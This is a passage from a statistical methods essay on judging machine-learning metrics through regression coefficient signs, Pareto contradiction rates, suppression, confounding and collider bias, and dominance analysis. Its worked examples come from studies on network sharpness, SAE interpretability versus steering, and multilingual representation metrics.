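| Function norm | 0.30 | 0.31 | + | +0.7 |
| Parameter norm | 0.65 | 0.70 | + | +2.3 |
| Path norm | 0.83 | 0.85 | − | −2.0 |
| Spectral norm | 0.16 | 0.17 | − | −0.6 |

In the regressions that pair the trace with function norm and with spectral norm, the sign of the trace's coefficient could easily be due to chance, so a rule based on signs alone would count noise as a pass in one case and a failure in the other. The evidence for a negative coefficient is borderline in the regression with path norm, because rounding in the published figures allows a t-statistic anywhere from −1.4 to −2.5. That regression's R² of 0.85 is not further evidence against the trace, since path norm alone gives an R² of 0.83.

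### The case for using the sign

On the two-factor view, sharper networks should have larger gaps than flatter networks of equal complexity. This is a claim about the trace's coefficient in a joint regression with complexity, so the trace's weak negative correlation with the gap does not contradict it. The joint regression is needed because networks with a high trace tend to have small weights. The R² values imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between the trace and parameter norm. Once parameter norm is in the regression, the trace's coefficient is positive, as predicted.

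By the same logic, a reliably negative joint coefficient is evidence against that pair of metrics. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, proposes using the sign of a key coefficient to test the whole regression. If the coefficient has the wrong sign and is statistically significant, something in the theory, data, method or interpretation needs correcting. Cheng and colleagues' rule does not require significance.

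The signs should also be consistent across settings. Cheng and colleagues tested the trace together with path norm in ten settings, and the trace's coefficient is negative in six of them, so its sign is not stable. When the finite-scale trace is paired with function norm, its coefficient has the predicted positive sign in eleven of twelve settings. That consistency supports the two-factor view much better than any single sign does.

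Kennedy also warns against adjusting a regression until a coefficient has the expected sign. With sixteen pairs to choose from, some will probably have two positive coefficients by chance. Choosing a pair by its signs in one setting and then testing it in others would avoid this problem.

### Why a negative sign may not refute the metric

As in the running example, a metric with a negative joint coefficient can still have a positive correlation with the outcome. One of Kennedy's examples is a regression of house prices on floor area, the number of bathrooms and whether the house has a family room. The family room gets a negative coefficient because, at a fixed floor area, it takes space from other rooms. The coefficient is correct, but it does not measure how much building an extra room would add to the price.

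Networks with equal path norms but different traces may also differ in complexity, because path norm measures it imperfectly. If networks with a higher trace are less complex in some way that path norm misses, the trace can get a negative coefficient even if sharpness itself increases the gap. *Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity* argues more generally that correlation with omitted variables can produce wrong signs, and advises against dropping a collinear predictor to fix them.

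The network's confidence is a plausible omitted variable. Cheng and colleagues kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, so the gap is almost the same as the test loss. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classifiers, confident mistakes on test data raise the test loss sharply. Confidence on the training data also flattens the training loss, which lowers the trace. More confident networks would then have a lower trace and a larger gap. Function norm, the size of the network's outputs, partly measures confidence. This may be why the trace's coefficient is not negative when the regression also includes function norm. A regression with the trace, path norm and function norm together would test this explanation, but Cheng and colleagues fitted the metrics only in pairs.

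The bound also does not imply the prediction about signs. It only limits how large the test loss can be, so a network with a higher limit can still have a smaller gap. The two-factor view adds the assumption that actual gaps rise and fall with the terms of the bound. A negative coefficient can be evidence against this assumption without contradicting the bound.

A positive coefficient also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the metric. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a constant changes their norm but not the classifier's error rate. In many deep networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doesn't change any output. Parameter norm has a positive coefficient in all four of its VGG13 pairs, but this kind of rescaling would change the norm without changing the gap. Penalising large weights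 during training often improves generalisation, but it also changes what the network learns.

### Nonlinear relationships

A linear regression can give a negative coefficient to a metric that always increases the outcome. Suppose complexity C is 0, 1 or 2, equally often, and

sharpness S = 1 + 2C − C²/2, plus or minus 0.25 at random

gap = C²/2 + 0.2 × S

At any fixed complexity, one more unit of sharpness increases the gap by 0.2. But in the linear regression, sharpness has a coefficient of −0.27. As complexity rises, the gap curves upwards and sharpness curves downwards, so a negative coefficient on sharpness helps correct the straight-line fit for complexity.

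*Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2024) shows that if the metric's relationship with the other predictors is linear, its coefficient is a weighted average of the outcome's slopes, so it cannot be negative when every slope is positive. That condition fails in the example because sharpness is a curved function of complexity. Controlling for complexity linearly can even produce more bias than leaving it out, as *The Bias from Misspecification of Control Variables as Linear* (Goff, 2014) shows for nonlinear controls.

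A coefficient's sign can also depend on the scale of the outcome. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a paper on surveys of wellbeing, describes a 2019 result by Bond and Lang that stretching or compressing a response scale, while keeping its order, can reverse virtually any finding based on it. The generalisation gap, unlike a survey answer, has a natural unit. But a theory that predicts only that the gap increases gives no reason to prefer the gap to its logarithm, and a coefficient in a linear regression could be positive for one and negative for the other.

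### The Pareto contradiction rate

To avoid assuming a linear relationship, Cheng and colleagues introduce the Pareto contradiction rate and give it more weight than the regression. The rate uses only pairs of networks in which one network is lower on both metrics. The theory predicts that this network has the smaller gap, and the rate is the share of these pairs in which that network has the larger gap. Here is an invented example with four networks.

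| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| X | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |

There are six pairs. The pair X and Y does not count, because X is less sharp but Y is less complex. In four of the remaining five, the network that is lower on both metrics has the smaller gap. The exception is X and Z, where X is lower on both but has the larger gap, so the rate is 1/5, or 20%.

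In the nonlinear example, the rate is zero, which is correct because the gap increases with both metrics. Replacing the gap with its logarithm does not change the rate.

However, the contradiction rate cannot show which of the two metrics matters. Suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4, gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and random complexity values of 3, 1, 4 and 2. Three pairs count because one network is lower on both metrics. None is a contradiction, because the network with lower sharpness always has the smaller gap. Reversing the complexity values to 2, 4, 1 and 3 also gives three pairs and no contradictions. A rate of zero is therefore compatible with a complexity metric that is pure noise, and it cannot be used to infer that metric's direction.

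The rate also leaves out every pair of networks on which the two metrics disagree. Cheng and colleagues report a contradiction ratio for each metric alone, the share of all pairs that it orders wrongly. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that count towards the Pareto rate is

(1 − ratio for sharpness − ratio for complexity) / (1 − 2 × Pareto rate)

On VGG13, the Hessian trace orders 63.3% of pairs wrongly, which is worse than guessing, and function norm orders 24.1% wrongly. Together they have a Pareto rate of 8.2%, but by the formula this rate comes from only the 15% of pairs (85 of 561) where the two metrics agree. The low rate largely reflects how well function norm does on those pairs.

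Comparing the Pareto rate with the single-metric ratios, as Cheng and colleagues do to argue that the two factors complement each other, is therefore misleading. The finite-scale trace orders 21.2% of pairs wrongly and function norm 24.1%, while their Pareto rate is 2.8%. Two metrics with those error rates would have a Pareto rate of about 8% even if their mistakes were independent, because both would seldom be wrong at once. The rise in R² from 0.82 for the finite-scale trace alone to 0.97 for both metrics together is clearer evidence that function norm adds information.

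The published figures also give the rate each pair would have if the theory predicted the opposite direction for sharpness. The table shows these rates for the trace on VGG13.

| Complexity metric | Sign of the trace in the regression | Pareto rate | Pareto rate with the trace reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function norm | + | 8.2% | 27% |
| Parameter norm | + | 13.4% | 20% |
| Path norm | − | 31.1% | under 1% |
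| Spectral norm | − | 53.6% | 27% |

In every row, the direction with the lower contradiction rate matches the sign of the regression coefficient. When the trace is paired with path norm, reversing the trace removes almost every contradiction, so the negative coefficient there is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the linear fit. This counts against using the trace and path norm to represent the theory on VGG13, though the 561 pairs of networks come from only 34 networks and are far from independent.

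For VGG13 without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training), the two methods disagree. Parameter norm explains 42% of the variance in the gap on its own, but its coefficient is negative when the regression also includes the finite-scale trace. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule the pair is directionally inconsistent, yet its Pareto rate is only 3.0%, which they cite as an example of how well finite-scale sharpness works. Reversing the sign of parameter norm, as the regression would suggest, raises the rate to 26%.

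One or two networks with very large values of both metrics and a very large gap could explain the conflict. For the sign to flip, the correlation between parameter norm and the finite-scale trace must be above 0.77, but the two metrics put only 38% of the pairs in the same order, fewer than expected if they were unrelated. Such networks could also explain why parameter norm alone has an R² of 0.42 but orders 46.7% of the pairs wrongly, which is close to chance.

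Kennedy describes a similar case, in which infant mortality appeared to rise with the number of doctors per person across the US states and the District of Columbia. The District has many doctors and pockets of extreme poverty, and dropping it from the data removed the wrong sign. A scatterplot of the 30 networks and a regression without the most extreme ones would show whether the negative sign holds for the rest.

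## What changes when a third variable is held fixed or used for selection?

Adding a variable to a regression can remove a misleading association or create one, depending on how that variable is causally related to the metric and the outcome.

### Four causal roles

In these diagrams, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. B is a metric, and Z is the third variable.

- **Common cause: B ← Z → behaviour.** Larger models might score higher on B and also be easier to steer. Holding model size fixed removes the part of the association that size produces.
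- **Intermediate step: B → Z → behaviour.** Z is a mediator, so holding it fixed removes part of B's own effect.
- **Shared nuisance: A ← Z → B.** Z distorts two metrics but does not affect the behaviour, so B's coefficient can reflect noise cancellation, as in the signal-and-nuisance example.
- **Common effect: B → Z ← behaviour.** Z is called a collider. Holding it fixed creates an association or distorts an existing one.

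*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates the last case, which is the least intuitive, with two unrelated diseases that can each put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients the diseases are negatively correlated, because a patient who doesn't have one is more likely to have the other. *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) calls this the inverse of confounding, since conditioning on a variable creates the bias instead of removing it.

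*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that selecting the sample by a collider distorts the association between its causes, as does including the collider in a regression. If a public library listed only SAE features that either had a clear description or steered well, the two qualities could be negatively correlated in the library even if they were unrelated in the full dictionary.

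### The same correlations from four diagrams

All four diagrams can produce the running example's correlations (0.50, 0.30 and 0.80) exactly. The table shows how raising B by one standard deviation would affect steering under each diagram.

| Causal role | Effect of raising B | Regression that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A is a common cause of B and steering | −0.28 | With A |
| A is an intermediate step between B and steering | +0.30 in total, −0.28 apart from the path through A | Without A for the total, with A for the rest |
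| A and B share a nuisance, and neither affects steering | 0 | Neither |
| A is a common effect of B and steering | +0.30 | Without A |

In every row, adding A changes B's coefficient from +0.30 to −0.28. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) explain in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* that researchers measure all three effects by this same change in a coefficient. Mediation and confounding are statistically identical, so researchers can tell them apart only by knowing the causes.

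Plotting the data doesn't show which analysis is right either. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, simulated four datasets in which the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of X, and X correlates 0.7 with a third variable Z. The scatterplots look alike, but the right analysis differs between the datasets.

| Role of Z | Slope without Z | Slope with Z | True total effect of X |
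|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Intermediate step | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Common effect | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| M-bias | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

In M-bias, Z shares one unmeasured cause with X and another with the outcome, but affects neither X nor the outcome. Adjusting for a common effect is a mistake, but here it changes the slope by almost the same amount as adjusting for a common cause, which is correct.

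D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues suggest using time order to choose control variables when subject knowledge is not enough. Adjusting only for variables measured before X gives the right total effect in their first three cases, but not under M-bias. For interpretability metrics, this rule supports controlling for settings that researchers fix before training, such as model size, architecture and training data. It doesn't apply to two metrics computed from the same finished model, because neither comes before the other.

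### Different effects in one table of coefficients

Even a regression with the right controls for one metric may have the wrong controls for another. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, show this with a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In their diagram, age affects smoking, both affect the chance of infection, and all three affect stroke. A regression on all three then gives coefficients with different meanings:

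- The coefficient for HIV is its total effect.
- The coefficient for smoking leaves out whatever smoking does by raising the chance of infection.
- The coefficient for age leaves out its effects through smoking and through HIV.

Now suppose an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. HIV's coefficient is still correct, but smoking's is confounded. Age's coefficient is biased too, because age and the unmeasured factor both affect smoking, which the regression holds fixed.

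The same problem affects rankings of metrics. If A is an intermediate step between B and steering, A's coefficient of +0.72 is its total effect, while B's coefficient of −0.28 is only the part of its effect that bypasses A. The two coefficients therefore measure different quantities. B's total effect is +0.30. Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate regression for each variable whose total effect you want to estimate.

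### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Researchers often hope that SAE features with clear meanings will also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models, five SAE architectures and six sparsity levels, ranging from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

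To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of a feature from passages that activate it, then used the description to predict which of 14 other passages would activate the feature. An SAE's score is the average accuracy over 100 randomly chosen features. To score steering, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

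Wang and colleagues compared the two scores with Kendall's τ. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable SAE also steers better. If there are no ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65% of pairs.

Architecture, sparsity and language model could each be a common cause of both scores. To control for them, Wang and colleagues calculated τ within matched groups and averaged the results. They define a matched group as SAEs that differ in only one of the three factors, but the SAEs in each group they report share only one factor and differ in the other two. For example, the 15 SAEs at each sparsity level come from three language models, so 75 of their 105 pairs compare SAEs trained on different models.

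The published figures also give τ for the pairs that differ in a given factor, which shows how much of the overall association that factor could explain.

| Factor | τ among pairs that share it | τ among pairs that differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Sparsity | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Language model | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The association is slightly stronger within language models than between them, so differences between models do not explain it. Sparsity may explain part of it. Sparser SAEs tend to be more interpretable, and if they also steer better, interpretability and steering will more often rank a pair of SAEs the same way when the two differ in sparsity. However, the standard error of the 0.17 is about 0.11, so its difference from 0.32 is only suggestive.

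The association also weakens as SAEs become less sparse. At about 50 active features, τ is 0.54. It falls to 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at both 160 and 320, then reaches −0.22 at 520 and −0.05 at 820. If the scores were unrelated, τ for 15 SAEs would lie between about −0.38 and +0.38 in 95% of samples, so −0.22 (p = 0.28) is weak evidence of a reversal. The paper labels ranges of this kind as confidence intervals, which is why the estimate of 0.54 lies outside its interval. The evidence for a decline is stronger, since a trend test that treats the six levels as independent gives a z-score of about −2.9.

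### Keeping only the effective features

Wang and colleagues suspected that many features cannot steer a model at all and might hide a stronger link among the features that can. They amplified each feature tenfold and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed. They then formed several subsets from the features with the largest changes, tested how well each subset steered, and kept the best one for each SAE. Average steering scores at least doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40.

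In the new analysis, the association with interpretability disappeared (τ = −0.07, interval −0.20 to +0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that, among the most effective features, interpretability is at best irrelevant and may be harmful.

Selecting features by a third variable can nearly remove the correlation between interpretability and steering, even if interpretability predicts steering across all features. Suppose that, across all features, interpretability correlates 0.30 with steering and 0.50 with the change in token confidence, and the change in confidence correlates 0.70 with steering. If all three are normally distributed, keeping only the tenth of features with the largest confidence changes reduces the correlation between interpretability and steering to about 0.01. A feature with an unclear meaning gets into that group only if something else gives it a strong effect on the output.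 Interpretability would still help someone choose features from the whole dictionary, but it would add almost nothing if they had already measured the change in confidence.

Restricting a variable's range also weakens its correlations. If interpretability and steering scores correlate at 0.50 across all features, they correlate at 0.23 among the tenth of features with the highest steering scores, because those steering scores vary less.

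These explanations fit a comparison of individual features better than they fit Wang and colleagues' data, where each data point is a whole SAE. The second analysis keeps all 90 SAEs and still takes their interpretability scores from a random sample of features instead of the selected ones, so the range of interpretability hasn't narrowed. Choosing the best subset for each SAE could still shrink the differences in steering between SAEs, and subsets of only a few features would give noisier scores.

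The outcome also changed between the two analyses, which is a more basic problem. The first used each SAE's steering score, while the second used the percentage by which feature selection improved that score. Suppose selection raises a less interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.50. Both improve by 150%, so the improvement is unrelated to interpretability, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. τ can therefore be near zero for the improvement even if interpretability is as strongly associated with the final score as it was with the score before selection.

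The result therefore shows that interpretable SAEs don't gain proportionally more from feature selection. Testing the stronger conclusion would require scoring the interpretability of each selected feature and comparing it with how well that feature steers, within a single language model and sparsity level.

### Pooling languages

In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026), the groups are languages. Ogunade asked whether measurements of a model's internal representations could predict which inputs would benefit from a larger model. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 9,000 test examples in 15 African languages. The outcome was how much the probability of the correct answer rose when a larger model replaced a smaller one.

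Two of the metrics describe the vectors that represent an example's tokens. Angular dispersion measures how widely the vectors' directions spread, and effective rank measures how many dimensions the vectors occupy. The correlations control for the smaller model's confidence, the number of tokens and how finely the tokeniser splits words.

| Metric | Share of variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
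|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Within languages, effective rank is a better predictor than angular dispersion, but someone who screened metrics by their pooled correlations would keep dispersion and discard effective rank. The pooled correlation for dispersion is still valid for forecasting in a system that serves all 15 languages, but dispersion works mostly by identifying the language, which the system could usually detect directly.

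Ogunade also tried a second outcome, which records whether switching models corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Its correlation with effective rank changes from +0.050 when languages are pooled to −0.027 within languages. The within-language value is not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

A pooled correlation combines the correlation within groups and the correlation between group averages:

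r_pooled = r_within × √[(1 − η²_x)(1 − η²_y)] + r_between × √(η²_x × η²_y)

Here x is the metric, y is the outcome, and η² is the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups. When η² is large for both x and y, the group averages can largely determine the pooled correlation and even reverse its sign.

For effective rank, the published between-language shares (4% for the metric and 13% for the outcome) are too small to explain the change. With shares that small, differences between languages could move the pooled correlation by at most 0.07. The within-language part is about −0.12, so the pooled correlation should be −0.05 or lower, but Ogunade reports −0.009. A likely reason is that the shares are for the raw variables, whereas the correlations are for what is left after removing the effects of the controls. Effective rank depends partly on the number of tokens, and what remains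 after controlling for length may differ much more between languages.

This may also be why a more general claim failed. Ogunade expected pooling to inflate correlations more for metrics with a larger η². Across 27 metrics, the correlation between η² and inflation was 0.415, but its interval included zero, and most of the correlation came from one of the three models that supplied the metrics. Ogunade's advice to report η² beside pooled correlations is sensible, but η² should be calculated after adjusting for the same controls.

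### Pooling models

A clearer reversal appears when researchers pool models. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, trained models to recognise names in one African language and tested them in another. Their metric, the cosine gap, measures how much more similar a model's representations are for a sentence and its translation than for an arbitrary pair of sentences. Each model contributes 132 language pairs.

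| Model | Parameters | Average cosine gap | Average F1 score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 126 million | 0.035 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| Serengeti | 278 million | 0.004 | 0.52 | +0.51 |
| AfroXLM-R | 550 million | 0.010 | 0.55 | +0.37 |
| All three pooled | | | | −0.18 |

Within every model, a larger gap goes with better transfer. The pooled correlation is negative because AfriBERTa has by far the largest average gap and the worst average performance. Someone choosing a training language for a given model needs the within-model correlation. The pooled correlation reflects differences between models, and three models are far too few to establish how average gap relates to average performance.

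Adding an indicator variable for each model to the regression removes these differences. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, this gives the same slope as subtracting each model's average from both the metric and the outcome. The reversal is then an ordinary sign flip from adding predictors, which here are the model indicators. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* makes the same connection with a medical example, where a treatment is unrelated to death until the regression includes the patient's sex.

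Model size can cause the same problem. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), one measure of how a model represents emotions has a rank correlation of −0.891 with size across 12 models. Size accounts for 79% of the variance in the metric's ranks, so an apparent link between this metric and behaviour could easily be due to size. Controlling for size would leave little variation in the metric to study, with so few models.

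Controlling for the number of parameters is more informative with a larger sample. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) applies this control when relating a metric called ID to accuracy across 255 vision models. The association remained significant on five of six datasets, with a partial correlation of −0.67 on ImageNet. The partial correlation was only −0.02 on Places-365, but that dataset also had the weakest association before the control.

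Controlling for size does not remove other differences between model families. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) notes that families also differ in training data, tokeniser and architecture, so it repeats its analysis within two families. Among Qwen2.5 models, size correlates at 0.89 with how closely a model's activations match brain activity. That figure comes from only six models and is sensitive to the two largest.

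Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, controlled for both model size and model family. They used 21 models from five families to test four metrics of how far a model shares its representations across languages. The outcome was average performance on five tasks in languages other than English, after training in English.

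To check for family differences, one study shuffled the performance scores only among models of the same family, recalculated the correlation, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the shuffled correlations rarely reach the observed one, differences between families cannot be the whole explanation. The metric ILO measures how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. It passed this test and the control for size. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.90. Another metric, ANC, measures how similarly individual neurons respond to translated sentences. Its association with performance came from differences between families.

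That is a good reason to prefer ILO, but it does not show that ANC measures something irrelevant. One family has a single model and the others average five, so the test could miss a modest relationship within families. Differences between families can also reflect a real effect. The OPT models, trained almost entirely on English text, have little sharing and transfer poorly. If their training data limits transfer by limiting sharing, sharing is an intermediate step, and comparing only within families discards evidence about it. If the data also limits transfer in other ways, such as by leaving the models with little knowledge of other languages, the comparison between families is confounded.

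## How does dominance analysis divide the credit, and where does it fail?

Dominance analysis measures how much R² each metric adds to every possible set of the others, then averages those amounts to divide up the total R². It therefore covers every position in which a metric can enter the regression, whereas zero-order correlations and unique contributions describe a metric only when it enters first or last, respectively.

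### The procedure

Budescu introduced the method in *Dominance Analysis* (1993). In his definition, one predictor dominates another if it is more useful in every subset regression. He and Azen later added weaker forms of dominance, which Luchman (2024), in *Relative importance analysis for count regression models*, sets out step by step. For p metrics, the procedure is:

1. Fit a regression for every non-empty subset of the metrics. There are 2^p − 1 of these, so three metrics need 7 regressions.
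2. For each metric, record the rise in R² when it joins each subset that does not already contain it, including the empty one.
3. Compare the metrics in pairs.

A pair can meet any of three standards:

- **Complete dominance:** A adds more than B to every subset that contains neither of them.
- **Conditional dominance:** A's average rise is larger than B's at every subset size, from no other metrics up to all of them.
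- **General dominance:** the average of A's averages is larger than the average of B's.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance. A metric's general dominance value is its overall average. Software does not always use these names; for example, *Dominance Statistics*, the guide to the Python package dominance-analysis, uses "interactional dominance" for a metric's unique contribution.

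The running example needs three regressions.

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| R² added to the empty set | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| R² added to the other metric | 0.188 | 0.028 |
| General dominance value | 0.219 | 0.059 |

A completely dominates B, and the two general values add up to the full R² of 0.278. With only two metrics, the general values have a simple form:

value of A = (R² + r_Ay² − r_By²) / 2

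value of B = (R² + r_By² − r_Ay²) / 2

When two metrics A and B predict a behaviour y, their general dominance weights differ by r_Ay² − r_By², however strongly A and B are correlated. Dominance analysis therefore always ranks them in the same order as the absolute values of their zero-order correlations with y.

This makes the values much steadier than coefficients. In the steering study by Khan and colleagues, the coefficient of maximum cosine changed sign as the assumed overlap with density rose from 0.70 to 0.95, but its general value stayed between 0.12 and 0.13, and density's stayed between 0.18 and 0.19. General values also give a fairer description of the two noisy measures of one property, which differ only in precision. A's coefficient was nearly five times B's, but its general value is about twice B's (0.218 and 0.110).

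### When the subsets disagree

With more metrics, the subsets can disagree about which of two is better. domir's *Tools to Support Relative Importance Analysis*, the guide to an R package, has an example with 32 cars. The outcome is fuel economy, and the predictors are the number of cylinders, the engine's layout (V-shaped or straight) and the type of transmission. The package's output implies these values of R²:

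| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Transmission | 0.360 |
| Layout | 0.441 |
| Cylinders | 0.726 |
| Transmission and layout | 0.686 |
| Transmission and cylinders | 0.759 |
| Layout and cylinders | 0.728 |
| All three | 0.762 |

The number of cylinders completely dominates the other two predictors. Neither layout nor transmission completely dominates the other, because layout is the better predictor alone (0.441 against 0.360) but adds less once the regression includes cylinders (0.002 against 0.033).

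| | Alone | Average, added to one other | Added to both others | General value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | 0.726 | 0.343 | 0.076 | 0.382 |
| Layout | 0.441 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 0.203 |
| Transmission | 0.360 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.177 |

Conditional dominance also fails, because transmission adds more than layout when entered last. Complete and conditional dominance always agree with three predictors and can differ only with four or more. Layout generally dominates transmission, 0.203 to 0.177, but that ranking depends on giving equal weight to a comparison in which layout adds more and one in which it adds less.

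General dominance almost always produces a winner, as Luchman notes, so a complete ranking by general values does not mean the evidence for it is consistent. In an example from the R package dominanceanalysis, six predictors explain how clerical staff at a financial company rated their departments. Complaint handling completely dominates the other five, and opportunities to learn come next. The remaining four show no consistent pattern of complete or conditional dominance, though their general values would still rank them.

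### The Shapley value of R²

Researchers in other fields have invented the same average several times. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed it in a 1980 textbook, and statisticians often call it LMG after them. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, points out that dominance analysis gives each predictor exactly the LMG share. Ecologists call it hierarchical partitioning. According to Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, Stufken noticed in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning amounts to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation.

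Lindeman, Merenda and Gold's version adds the metrics to the regression one at a time, records the rise in R² for each, and averages over all p! possible orders. Several orders put the same set S of metrics before metric i, and for all of them the rise is the same. Collecting those orders gives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ R²(S with i) − R²(S) ]

where |S| is the number of metrics in S and the sum runs over every set without i. The weights give each subset size the same total, 1/p, and divide it equally among the subsets of that size. This is also how the general dominance value weights them, so the two calculations agree.

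Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms. For metrics and R², they are:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the R² of the full regression.
- **Symmetry:** two metrics that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
- **Null player:** a metric that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one adds together the R² values for two outcomes, such as steering success and refusal rate, each metric's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two outcomes.

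(SHAP, which came up earlier as a way to explain non-linear models, applies the same rule to something else. It divides up a model's individual predictions, whereas dominance analysis divides up the fit over the whole table.)

The axioms determine how to divide a sum, but they don't show that the resulting shares measure importance. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, writes that nobody has worked out what the axioms imply statistically, and that all importance measures still lack a convincing theoretical basis.

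The null-player axiom does not guarantee that a metric with a zero coefficient gets zero credit. If the correlation between A and B in the running example were 0.60 instead of 0.80, B's coefficient would be zero and B would add nothing to A. Its general value would still be 0.045, because B predicts the outcome when A is absent. Feldman regarded this as a defect and designed an alternative, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). PMVD also averages over orders, but it uses weights that depend on the data, so that a metric with a zero coefficient gets zero.

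Grömping defends the LMG share on causal grounds. Suppose B affects steering only through A. B's coefficient is then zero even though B matters, so B deserves some credit. If instead A causes both B and steering, B deserves none. The regression is identical in both cases, so she considers LMG's tendency to equalise shares a sensible precaution when the causal structure is unknown. In her simulations with four predictors, PMVD was clearly more variable than LMG when the predictors were positively correlated.

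That is a good argument against insisting on zero, but it doesn't make 0.045 the right answer in either case. B's total effect accounts for 0.09 of the variance in the first case and none in the second, and the general value is halfway between them. Someone who knows how the metrics are causally related can do better than this average.

### Sign flips and suppressors

Dominance values are never negative, since adding a metric to a least-squares regression cannot lower R². They therefore cannot show the direction of an association. In the running example, B's value of 0.059 could belong to a metric with a positive, negative or zero coefficient.

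Changing the correlation between A and B from 0.80 to 0.28 makes this concrete. It leaves every R² in the analysis the same.

| Correlation between A and B | R² of A, B and both | General values | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.250, 0.090, 0.278 | 0.219, 0.059 | +0.72 | −0.28 |
| 0.28 | 0.250, 0.090, 0.278 | 0.219, 0.059 | +0.45 | +0.17 |

Only one of the two tables has a sign flip, but complete, conditional and general dominance are the same in both. A researcher who switched from coefficients to dominance analysis because of a puzzling negative sign would no longer see the sign, but the suppression behind it would still be there.

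In the phrasal-verb study, Houghton and colleagues wanted to know whether frequent phrases have lower scores. Dominance analysis cannot answer this because it doesn't give the sign of a relationship. For the subword probe on Whisper's decoder, the published correlations give general dominance values of 0.0004 for frequency and 0.017 for predictability, which is a fair summary of how little frequency predicts.

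An older measure does keep the sign. It multiplies each coefficient by the metric's zero-order correlation, which gives 0.361 for A and −0.083 for B, and these also add up to R². Hoffman proposed it in 1960, and Pratt later defended it with his own axioms. Grömping rejects it because a share of explained variance should not be negative. She reports that its current advocates treat a negative product as abnormal and look for its cause before ranking anything. The measure is hard to defend as a way to divide credit, but B's negative product is a useful warning that dominance analysis leaves out.

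Pure suppressors cause another difficulty. In the classical suppression example, B does not correlate with the outcome, so it adds nothing alone, but it adds 0.141 after A, which makes its general value 0.070. That is more than B gets in the running example, where it does correlate with the outcome. Whether B deserves this credit depends, as before, on whether importance means association with the outcome or usefulness for prediction.

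Subtracting a metric's general dominance value from its R² as the only predictor can reveal suppression, which may show up as a negative difference. Grömping calls this difference the joint contribution and recommends reporting it. It is −0.070 for both metrics in the classical example but +0.031 for both in the running example, so this check, like commonality analysis, misses the sign flip there.

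### Copies of the same metric

Symmetry requires identical metrics to get identical shares, so adding a copy of a metric reduces the original's share. The analysis in this table includes B and several exact copies of A.

| Versions of A in the regression | Value of each version | Value of B | Total for all versions of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.059 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.229 |
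| 3 | 0.078 | 0.043 | 0.234 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.242 |

Adding a second version of A to the analysis cuts A's dominance value almost in half, even though A, B and the behaviour stay the same. With seven versions, each has a slightly lower value than B, although A alone explains nearly three times as much of the outcome as B does.

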